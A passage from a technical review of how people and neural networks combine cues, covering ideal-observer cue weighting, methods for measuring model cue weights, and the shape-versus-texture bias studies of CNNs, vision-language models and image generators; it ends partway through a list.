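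These two results are compatible because the variance hardly changes near its minimum. If two cues are equally reliable and an observer gives one a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the combined error grows by 2%. A variance test can therefore distinguish combining from switching but is poor at detecting slightly wrong weights. Meijer and colleagues confirmed this with simulations. They also point out that Alais and Burr had trained their participants extensively on locating sounds, which may have taught the participants to trust their hearing.

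Other studies find that the gain itself is smaller than the ideal. *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* (Arnold, Petrie and colleagues, 2019) found this for judgments of location and of rate from sight and sound. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, people judged an object's weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better of the two, but less precisely than the ideal, and 6 of the 30 participants did better with a single cue. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, nobody had a significantly lower threshold with both cues than with the better one. That result is harder to interpret, because people who can choose when to answer may use a second cue to answer sooner instead of more precisely.

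Some apparent failures may also arise because researchers usually assume normally distributed errors when they calculate the ideal. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* shows that optimal cue combination can look suboptimal by that standard when the errors follow a different distribution. For all these reasons, researchers comparing a model with people need human data from the same task and cannot substitute the ideal observer.

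### Choosing between categories

An observer who has to choose between "cat" and "elephant" cannot answer with a weighted average, but it can combine the evidence for each. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, derive the rule for text and images, and it holds for any two cues. If $A$ and $B$ are the two categories, Bayes' rule gives

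$$\log\frac{P(A\mid x_1,x_2)}{P(B\mid x_1,x_2)}=\log\frac{P(x_1\mid A)}{P(x_1\mid B)}+\log\frac{P(x_2\mid A)}{P(x_2\mid B)}+\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last term is the prior, the observer's preference before it has any evidence. Each cue adds its evidence to the prior as log-odds. The rule needs no separate weights, because an unreliable cue is about equally likely under either category and so adds close to zero.

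Suppose a certain outline is nine times as likely for a cat as for an elephant, and a certain skin is four times as likely for an elephant as for a cat. An observer with no initial preference should favour "cat" by 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. If the same observer is in a zoo's elephant house, where it expects elephants to be three times as common as cats, the odds for "cat" fall to 3 to 4, and the best answer is "elephant". The cues have not changed, but an experimenter who saw only the answers might wrongly conclude that the observer had begun to rely more on skin.

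The prior also complicates the measurement of single cues. In the elephant house, the outline alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for a cat, and the skin alone gives 1 to 12. Multiplying these gives 1 to 4, which is wrong because it counts the prior twice. Dividing once by the prior odds, 1 to 3, restores the correct 3 to 4. The experimenter therefore has to measure the observer's preference with no cue at all, as Barua and colleagues do by giving a model only the question. (They also fit a weight for each source, to allow for models that count one of them too heavily.)

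The rule assumes that the two cues are independent within a category, which is Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition. Adding up the evidence is nearly the best an observer can do when a category comes close to meeting this condition. A good observer would depart from the rule if the category didn't, for example because it combined several breeds, each with its own shape and coat.

### When an observer should stop combining

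In the cases so far, both cues described the same thing, but often they don't. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* gives the example of a pedestrian who hears a loud engine and sees a car across the street. The pedestrian should combine the two cues only if the noise comes from that car. If it comes from another car nearby, averaging the two positions could be dangerous.

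Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, worked out what an ideal observer does when it is unsure whether the cues have a common source. It calculates the probability $p$ that they do, then mixes the combined estimate with the estimate from the relevant cue alone:

$$\hat{s}_1=p\,\hat{s}_{\text{combined}}+(1-p)\,x_1$$

The probability $p$ depends on how far apart the cues are compared with their errors, and on how common shared sources are in general. In the example of the sharp picture and the text, suppose the observer must estimate only where the mark in the picture is, and initially considers one source as likely as two and every position on the line equally likely. When the cues are at 0.50 and 0.60, $p$ is about 0.70 and the observer answers 0.514. When they are at 0.50 and 0.90, $p$ is about 0.0002 and the observer answers 0.50, whereas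 an observer who always combined the cues would answer 0.58.

To test the model, Körding and colleagues played sounds and flashed patterns at five positions, 5° apart, and asked 19 people to report where each had been. With four adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 data points. A model that always combined the cues explained far less well how strongly the flash shifted the perceived position of the sound. This effect weakened as the flash and sound moved apart, and *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of such studies, describes the change from combining the cues to separating them as gradual.

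The probability $p$ changes with the cues, so no fixed pair of weights describes this observer. In the example above, the text should have a weight of 0.2, but an answer of 0.514 implies a weight of only 0.14. Even a small conflict makes the observer slightly doubt that the cues belong together. Meijer and colleagues suggest that such doubt could explain why their participants relied too much on vision.

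In a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the outline and the skin conflict very strongly. An observer might attribute them to separate sources, for instance by taking the object for a toy cat sewn from grey leather. So the cue it follows in that picture may not be the one that most influences how it sees an ordinary cat.

### Measuring the weights of a model

The procedure for a model follows the one for people:

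1. Give the model each cue alone, many times and over a range of true values, and measure its errors.
2. Calculate the weights and the combined error that an ideal observer with those single-cue errors would have.
3. Give it both cues with small conflicts in both directions, mixed with trials that have no conflict.
4. Fit the weight that best predicts the answers. For one numerical answer, the weight of the first cue is $(\hat{s}-x_2)/(x_1-x_2)$, so an answer of 0.52 to cues at 0.50 and 0.60 gives 0.8.
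5. Make one cue less reliable, for example by blurring the image, and repeat the whole procedure.

The last step matters because a model that always gives images a weight of 0.8 would match the ideal weight at one level of blur by luck, but not at the others.

The conflict in step 3 must be small compared with the model's own errors. Ernst and Banks kept their conflicts below 11% of the ridge's height. Meijer and colleagues set the conflict to each person's threshold for locating sounds. Their simulations showed that this was enough to detect an error of about 0.06 in the weight.

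The single-cue measurements need calibration, because models often have systematic errors. If a model answered 0.5 to every badly blurred picture, its answers would have no variance, and the formula would give the useless picture all the weight. To avoid this, the experimenter can compare the answers with the true values, correct any constant offset or stretching, and calculate the variance of the remaining errors. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduces BayesBench, a benchmark with tasks such as locating a mark on a line, and calculates the ideal weights both with and without this correction.

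Their corrected version also allows for errors that vary together, which seems likely when one network processes both cues. If $c$ is the covariance of the errors, the best weight for the first cue is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_2^2-c}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c}$$

If the picture has an error of 0.04 and the text has an error of 0.08, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the picture's optimal weight from 0.8 to 1. A model that ignored the text would then look biased by the simple formula, even though no other weighting would give a smaller error.

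Averaging errors over several models can also make them seem to combine cues when they don't. Suppose half the models have an error of 1 with images and 2 with text, and the other half have the reverse. The average error is 1.5 with either cue alone. If every model used only its better cue when given both, the average error would fall to 1 without any combining. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* describes this problem in studies of people. The remedy is to compare each observer's error with both cues to its error with its better cue alone.

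### Where a model's variability comes from

A person shown the same ridge twice may give different answers because the nervous system is noisy. A neural network normally does the same calculation each time, so the experimenter needs another source of variability.

A language model can choose its words at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Ma and colleagues did this with the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is, fixed at 0.7. The experimenter's choice of temperature affects how precise the model seems. For a one-word answer, halving the temperature squares the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 and the psychometric function becomes steeper, even though the model processes the input in the same way. The point of equal preference does not change, so it is safer to compare across studies than the slope.

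Another option is to put the randomness in the stimulus by drawing each trial's image with new random noise. The resulting variability shows how well the model handles image noise, and the experimenter can show people the same images.

Instead of sampling answers, the experimenter can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the two candidate answers. Barua and colleagues average each answer's log-probability over its tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage, and take the difference between the two averages. This gives a graded measurement from a single trial, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, and a next-word probability only approximates a degree of belief.

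Some vision models don't give answers, so researchers compare their internal responses instead. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 45 image encoders by measuring the angle between a model's internal responses to a faint pattern and to a plain field. No model followed the human curve for detecting faint patterns, though some came closer when detecting one pattern on top of another. Cai and colleagues tried several measures of distance and kept the one that agreed best with human data, so the partial agreement may be somewhat overstated.

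### Prompts and response scales

People in an experiment get instructions, and models get prompts, but a small change of wording can matter much more to a model. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the faintest pattern that each of eight open models could detect. They made images of random noise at 160 levels of contrast, with patterns from coarse to fine, and asked whether a pattern was present. For each level, they used ten different noise images and recorded how often the model answered yes. They then fitted a psychometric function,

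$$P(c)=1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

where $c$ is the contrast, $\alpha$ sets the position of the curve and $\beta$ sets its steepness. The threshold was the contrast at which the fitted curve reached 50%.

They repeated this with 25 versions of the question, replacing "pattern" with words such as "structure" or "texture", or changing the word order. The answers of the InternVL2.5 models often changed with the wording, while those of LLaVA-1.5 were more stable. Averaged over all the prompts, the curve of sensitivity against pattern fineness had a correlation with the human curve of 0.86 for the smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL, but only 0.31 for the larger one. A study that used one prompt and one model could therefore have reached a very different conclusion from a study that used another prompt or model.

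With a yes-or-no question, an observer's threshold depends on both what it can see and how willing it is to say yes, and a different word for "pattern" could change either. The fitted curve makes this worse because it assumes that a model never answers yes when the contrast is zero. Ernst and Banks avoided the problem by asking which of two ridges was taller, so an inclination to say yes had no effect. Stable answers don't rule out this bias, since a model that said yes to everything would be perfectly stable.

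Numerical answers raise a different difficulty, because a model's scale may not match the experimenter's. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In each trial, the model saw a reference image, such as a line, and gave it a number. It then saw a second image of the same kind and gave it a number on the same scale. Each trial began a new conversation, so answers from earlier trials could not influence later ones.

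Yang and Chen fitted Stevens's power law, which psychologists use to relate the physical size of a stimulus to its perceived size. If $S$ is the true ratio between the two stimuli and $R$ is the ratio between the two answers, the law predicts $R=S^{\alpha}$. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope $\alpha$:

$$\ln R=\beta_0+\alpha\ln S$$

Yang and Chen used 48 pairs for each of twelve visual properties, and left slope out of this fit. For length, area, angle and the number of lines in a texture, the exponent $\alpha$ was between 0.985 and 1.001, so the answers were almost proportional to the stimulus. For lightness it was about 0.88, so doubling the stimulus multiplied the answer by only 1.84. For three colour scales it was negative, from −0.75 to −0.53. On the grey scale, Yang and Chen had used darker shades for higher values, while GPT-5.5 gave higher numbers to lighter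 shades.

A model with such a reversed scale would follow a colour cue but read it backwards, so in a cue-conflict experiment it would seem to give the cue a negative weight. Experimenters could detect this by measuring the response to each cue alone before putting any cues in conflict.

### What a match with the ideal observer proves

Passing every test would not by itself show that a model shares the human concept it is judging. A model that passes weights each cue by how reliable its estimates from that cue are, reduces its errors by the predicted amount when it combines cues, and stops combining cues that are too far apart. People come close to doing the same.

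A model can match an ideal observer's cue weights without sharing human abstractions, because the ideal weights depend only on the errors and on how often cues share a source. Anything that learns to make its errors small will approach them. Navigation software, for example, can weight a satellite position and a speedometer reading by inverse variance without having a concept of a road. *Setting up for failure* (2025) reports that a trained network reproduced an ideal observer's beliefs about the positions of a sight and a sound, including the split into two likely positions when the cues were far apart. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) distinguishes ideal-observer models, which specify what an observer should calculate, from networks, which show how training could produce such calculations. A match therefore shows that two systems have found the same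 solution to a problem.

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that convergence is supposed to happen this way, with different learners facing the same problem in the world and finding the same answer. That is true of the weighting rule, but the hypothesis is about whether learners discover for themselves which quantities are worth tracking. In these experiments, the experimenter chose the quantity to judge, such as height or position, and named it in the instructions.

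Two ideal observers can give different answers to a picture of a cat with elephant skin if one sees outlines sharply and texture poorly, and the other has the opposite strengths. The disagreement would disappear if the experimenter blurred each observer's better cue until the two cues were equally reliable.

Departures from the ideal are more informative because the formula does not explain them. Meijer and colleagues' participants relied too much on vision even when their hearing was equally precise. A model that made the same error with equally reliable cues would resemble people in more than good estimation, although a model trained on human data might have learned the error from that data.

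## Images whose shape and texture disagree

The picture of a cat with elephant skin comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply small learned filters across an image, and in 2018 they were the standard image classifiers. Many researchers believed that these networks recognized objects by assembling edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole shapes. But the networks could still classify images after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but almost no texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on shape or texture by showing them images in which the two conflicted.

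### The original experiment

The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. They also collected 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur, and the bottle textures showed many bottles together. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly, because an image that combines two sources is a poor test of whether an observer relies on shape or texture if the observer can't recognize both.

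Geirhos and colleagues combined the photographs by style transfer, a technique best known for repainting a photograph in the style of a famous artist. The algorithm adjusts an image step by step until the layout of a trained network's responses to it matches the layout for the object photograph, and the overall statistics of those responses match the statistics for the texture photograph. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture categories were the same.

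Ten people saw all 1,280 images in a session of about 47 minutes. Each image appeared for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures) before a noise pattern replaced it to limit further processing in the brain. People had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and said that no answer was right or wrong. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

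The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all the answers that matched one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People (average) | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an "Indian elephant". Its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

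Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the texture, and the answers hardly changed, so people seem to use shape by default. They told another ten to ignore the shape, but these people still gave mostly shape answers. In a separate experiment, the team made conflicts without style transfer, by cutting texture photographs to the outline of another object. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with style transfer. How much people and networks differ therefore depends partly on how the images are made. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the borrowed texture included recognizable outlines.

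### Changing the training images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks relied on texture because it is often enough to classify ImageNet images. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet images. To remove this shortcut, they repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When trained and tested on the repainted images, the patch network scored only 10%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79%. This ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of image distortion except blur, but less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images.

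The same architecture can therefore acquire either preference. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for less artificial ways to change a network's preference. They first showed that networks have no particular difficulty with shape. They used pictures of a large letter built from copies of a smaller one, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

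Part of the preference for texture came from a routine step in training. Engineers usually train classifiers on random crops of each photograph, some as small as 8% of its area, and a small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then returned to random crops and added one change after another, each on top of the earlier ones:

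| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations explain the gain better than the objective does. Architecture had some effect too, but replacing every convolution with attention, the operation that transformers are built on, only lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate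 visual system, had the highest Brain-Score of its family, meaning it matched neural recordings best, but its shape bias was 20.3%, far from the human preference for shape.

### A simulated infancy

Blur, noise and distorted colour roughly resemble what people experience early in life. Newborns see blurred images with little colour, and they miss faint contrasts. For *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. They assigned a network an age at each stage of training and degraded the training images to match vision at that age. Images for young ages were blurred and nearly grey, and both effects faded as the assigned age increased.

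The treatment of contrast was more unusual. Any image can be broken down into waves, from coarse ones that carry the broad layout to fine ones that carry detail. At age $t$ in months, Lu and colleagues deleted every wave whose strength was below

$$T_t=\frac{\beta\,P_{\max}\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest wave in the image and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it falls. With $\beta=0.0001$ and a sensitivity of 0, a wave survives only if it has at least a ten-thousandth of the strength of the strongest. At full adult sensitivity the threshold is 0 and the whole image gets through.

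Lu and colleagues trained three main versions of ResNet-50 on ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs. The simulated age of the network's vision increased by four, two or one months with each pass through the data, and the versions also differed in their contrast settings. Their shape biases were 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90 respectively, compared with 0.34 for a network trained only on sharp images. These figures are medians over the 16 categories, so they are not exactly comparable with the averages above. The four-month version was slightly more accurate than the network trained on sharp images, at 65.0% against 63.0%, while the two-month version was about four points less accurate.

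Most of the effect came from contrast. In tests based on the middle version, contrast development alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, blur alone gave 0.41, and all three together gave 0.85. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong coarse waves carry an object's structure, while weak ones carry little more than texture. When they shuffled the ages, so that the network saw the same mixture of degraded images in random order, its shape bias stayed lower from about the twentieth simulated month onwards.

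Other human-like behaviour came with the preference for shape:

- *Hidden shapes.* In one set of pictures, the elements of a scene such as a forest or a market are arranged to form a larger shape, such as a cat. The slowest-ageing version, trained this time on ImageNet, named the shape in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary network.
- *Blurred images.* As blur increased, the middle version's accuracy declined about as gradually as people's, while the ordinary network's dropped sharply.
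- *Noise and weather.* Under severe noise, blur or simulated bad weather, the middle version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network.
- *Deliberate attacks.* Under the strongest version of one standard attack, which makes small changes to an image to fool a network, its accuracy was 39% instead of 11%.

General-purpose models also did poorly on the hidden shapes. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 15.2%. That comparison is less convincing, because the printed instruction was to choose one of 1,000 ImageNet labels and did not mention a hidden shape. A model that had detected both the forest and the cat could reasonably have named the forest.

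This study is good evidence for Linsley and Serre's idea that more lifelike training can make networks more human. The convergence was partly guided, since Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a smaller collection and picked one version for its high shape bias. But without further tuning, the chosen settings also worked on other collections, and the middle version's settings worked on eight other architectures. The result gives mixed support to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The network came to use the same evidence as humans, but it did so after receiving visual input with a human-like history, which is what one would expect if shared concepts depend on similar sensors.

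Language can also shift a network towards shape. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tried two methods. One trains the network directly for a kind of representational similarity, by rewarding it when the similarities among its responses to images match those among a language model's codes for descriptions of the images' categories. The other passes image information through a frozen part of a language model before the network classifies the image. Both methods produced more shape answers and fewer texture answers on the researchers' own conflict images.

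Gowda and colleagues tested no people and reported the result only as a chart, so it is unclear how close the shift brought the networks to people. It is also unclear whether the meaning of the descriptions caused the shift. On other tests, swapping in the wrong descriptions removed some or all of the benefit, but the team did not report that check for the conflict images.

### Larger models and image generators

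Some models reach a high shape bias without any simulated infancy. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, which set a record for human-like preference for shape over texture, scoring 87% after training on four billion images. A much smaller vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 42%. This fits Wentworth's claim that more capable systems need less similarity to people before they converge, but the two models differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

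The highest scores belong to image generators. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned models that draw pictures from text into classifiers. Two of the models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, generate images by removing noise, and the method for these has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. Have the model reconstruct the image once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat".
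3. Choose the category whose reconstruction is closest to the original.

Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93%, and Parti 92%. Parti calculates how probable an image is given each prompt and doesn't use noise. Individual people range from 92% to 99%.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise was partly responsible, because it obscures fine texture before overall shape. When they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with this kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added the noise to the test images too. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Parti doesn't use it. Imagen also worked from images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which lose some fine texture, but Parti and Stable Diffusion reached the human range at higher resolutions.

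These generators differ from ordinary classifiers in size, data and design. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the training objective. They used a type of network that can both classify an image $x$ into a category $y$ and estimate how probable the image itself is. The two abilities correspond to the two terms of

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

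They trained 11 networks of the same design, giving the second term a weight $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and the first a weight of $1-\alpha$. Mixing the two terms gave the most human-like shape bias and the best results on their five other comparisons with people. They also cite Wolff and colleagues, who found that filtering fine detail out of an ordinary classifier's input partly reproduces the generators' advantage. Learning to generate images is therefore one way to get a human-like score, but there are others, and some of them in effect hide the texture.

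### Vision-language models and the wording of the question

Researchers can question a vision-language model in words, so they can test its preference for shape or texture under different instructions, as Geirhos and colleagues did with people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the conflict images to a wide range of these models and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. GPT-4V had the lowest shape bias, at 47.9%, and a version of InstructBLIP had the highest, at 73.8%. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1%. Models with a larger language component did not reliably score higher. The three sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, from smallest to largest, scored 59.2%, 57.2% and 56.0%.

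Neutral changes of wording made little difference. Across five versions of the question, the shape bias of the smallest LLaVA-NeXT stayed between 59.2% and 60.2%. Asking a model to identify the "primary texture" had more effect, and Gavrikov and colleagues also used a language model to search for prompts that would push answers towards shape or texture. With these methods, InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias ranged from about 49% to 72%, while the share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed. Its shape bias with the neutral question was 68.3%, so most of the movement was towards texture.

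People show a similar pattern. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, people's shape bias was about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape, down from 96%. Instructions can change how much people and models rely on a cue, but neither can fully switch to the other cue on request. A vision-language model's shape-bias score therefore depends on the question as well as the model, and a fair comparison with people has to give both the same instructions.

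The smallest LLaVA-NeXT ranked the shape and texture categories as its top two answers on only 17.7% of images. A good observer would often do so, because it would add up the evidence from both cues. The two other models examined in this way were also almost certain of one cue. Since the image encoders had passed on information about both, Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the language part of the model discards one of them.

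These scores are now old. When Lu and colleagues compared their networks with large multimodal models in 2025, they took the models' shape biases from Gavrikov and colleagues. Recent work with the test has mostly concerned small research networks, such as the nine versions of ResNet-34 in *The Shape of Events* (2026). Nobody appears to have published scores on these images for GPT-5 or its successors, for Gemini 2.5 or later, or for any Claude model. This is a serious gap, because recent general-purpose models matter most for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

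### Preference, ability and shared errors

A model with a shape bias of 96% chooses shape over texture as often as people do when the two conflict. It may still be bad at recognizing shapes, because the score is a ratio and can rise when a model gets worse at texture. One of Hermann and colleagues' networks learned from a puzzle instead of labels: it had to work out how far someone had rotated each photograph. They then trained a classifier on top of it and compared it with a network trained on labels throughout:

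| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rotation puzzle | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |

The network trained on rotation seems more human than the comparison network when judged by its ratio of shape answers to texture answers, but it recognized almost no more shapes. Nearly all of the gain came from recognizing fewer textures, and more than half of its answers matched neither the shape nor the texture.

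A network can also get a low shape score even though it represents shape internally. Hermann and colleagues tested AlexNet, which usually answers by texture. They trained a simple classifier on the responses of its last convolutional layer, and it identified the shape of 77.9% of the conflict images and the texture of 65.6%, where guessing would give about 6%. Later layers lost some of the information about shape, and the network used little of the rest in its answers.

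Differences in how well people and networks use each cue alone help explain the original result. Geirhos and colleagues found that both recognized nearly all of the texture photographs, but that networks were much worse than people at recognizing black silhouettes and line drawings. If an outline alone is a poor cue for a network, an ideal observer with the same weakness would also rely on texture. The networks may also have failed because silhouettes and line drawings look unlike anything in their training. People's preference for shape is harder to explain by what they can perceive, because they could identify an elephant from a patch of skin but hardly ever did so when the skin was on a cat.

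Two observers with the same shape bias can also fail on different images. Jaini and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images with how often they would be by chance. They used 17 sets of distorted or altered images, including the shape–texture conflicts:

| Model | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
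| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 0.18 |

Networks with a higher shape bias often make more human-like errors, but not always. Adding noise to ResNet-50's test images as well as its training images raised its shape bias by 21 points but made its errors less like people's than the ordinary network's were. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts. Using 80 phrasings of each category instead of one lowered its shape bias by 23 points but made its errors slightly more human-like. The networks produced by Geirhos and colleagues' repainting method have a high shape bias, but the one that Lu and colleagues tested found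 only 14.3% of the hidden shapes.

Chang Ortega and colleagues report an error consistency of about 0.39 between one person and another. Imagen prefers shape slightly more than the average person does, but its error consistency with people is 0.31, so the images it gets wrong still differ noticeably from the ones people get wrong.

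## Checking the shape and texture result by removing or isolating cues

The stylised images and the shape-bias score have several faults. Some exaggerate how much networks rely on texture, and others exaggerate how much people rely on shape. Researchers have tried to fix the conflict images, and have also designed experiments without conflicting cues, in which they remove one cue from a photograph or show one cue alone.

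### Faults in the images

Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with texture, so an image meant to combine the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair also contains contours of chairs. A network that answers "chair" may have recognized those contours, but its answer counts as a texture response. Geirhos and colleagues had accepted this in their definition of texture, which included many bottles side by side even though each bottle has a shape.

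*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* tested how well style transfer separates shape from texture. For each category, it compared networks' accuracy on the stylised images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the stylised shapes correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not with accuracy on silhouettes, so the images seem to preserve local contours better than whole outlines. Accuracy on the stylised textures also correlated with accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures still contained some shape information.

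The borrowed texture also covers the background. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from the whole image, so the texture has an advantage because it fills more of the picture. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, measured this advantage by fading the background to white in steps. They adapted a test for children, who from about age two extend a new word to objects of the same shape. In each trial, a network processed an anchor image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. The trial counted as a shape decision if the network's internal response to the anchor was closer to its response to the shape match than to its response to the texture match.

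A standard ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials when texture covered the whole image, but in slightly more than half when the background was white. With a white background, the vision transformers chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials. An untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape, which suggests that overlapping pixels explain part of this preference. But every network still chose shape more often than texture when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions. With invented shapes and textures, the preference for shape was weaker, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large.

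People saw the same textured backgrounds and still answered by shape, so the difference between people and networks remains. But the backgrounds suggest another explanation for that difference, that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings.

The answer icons may also have affected the human result, because they showed the outline of each category. Someone who noticed both a cat's shape and elephant skin, and had no reason to prefer either answer, may have clicked the icon that looked like the picture. The people whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape used the same icons, so their remaining preference for shape doesn't rule this out. A direct test would repeat the original experiment with written category names.

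The borrowed textures are also hard to recognize. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of stylised images. They were right about the shape 78% of the time and about the texture only 42%. People had recognized almost all of the original texture photographs, so style transfer must have made many of them unrecognizable. An observer with no preference, who recognized the two cues independently at these rates and picked at random after recognizing both, would have a shape bias of about 71%. The 96% that Geirhos and colleagues measured is well above this, so people probably do prefer shape, but by less than the score suggests.

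### Faults in the score

The shape bias is a ratio, so a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one that names them on 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise while a model gets worse at naming both. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports this effect in networks whose numbers were stored with less and less precision, down to two bits. The networks became less accurate and less able to use either cue, while their shape bias on the stylised images went up.

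A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, but the original scoring ignores all labels outside the 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", its answer counts as "cat". With all the labels allowed, convolutional networks named the shape on an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture on 21%, so most of their answers matched neither cue. Restricting the labels to the 16 categories hardly changes the shape bias of ResNet-50, which is just under 20% with the full list and 22% with the short one, but it lowers the shape bias of one network trained to resist deliberate attacks from 90% to 74%.

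The short list also makes the comparison fairer by giving networks the same 16 choices that people had. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer because silhouettes and sketches look so different from the photographs networks train on. They acknowledged in a footnote that many of the stylised images seemed hard for both people and networks. Researchers still use the score. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) takes the human value of 0.96 as a target, but warns that a model could reach it by giving a few shape answers and nonsense answers for the other images.

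### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided conflicts by weakening one kind of information in ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy each observer lost. They used 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a standard ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Each photograph had five versions:

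- the original;
- the image cut into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled, to disrupt overall shape;
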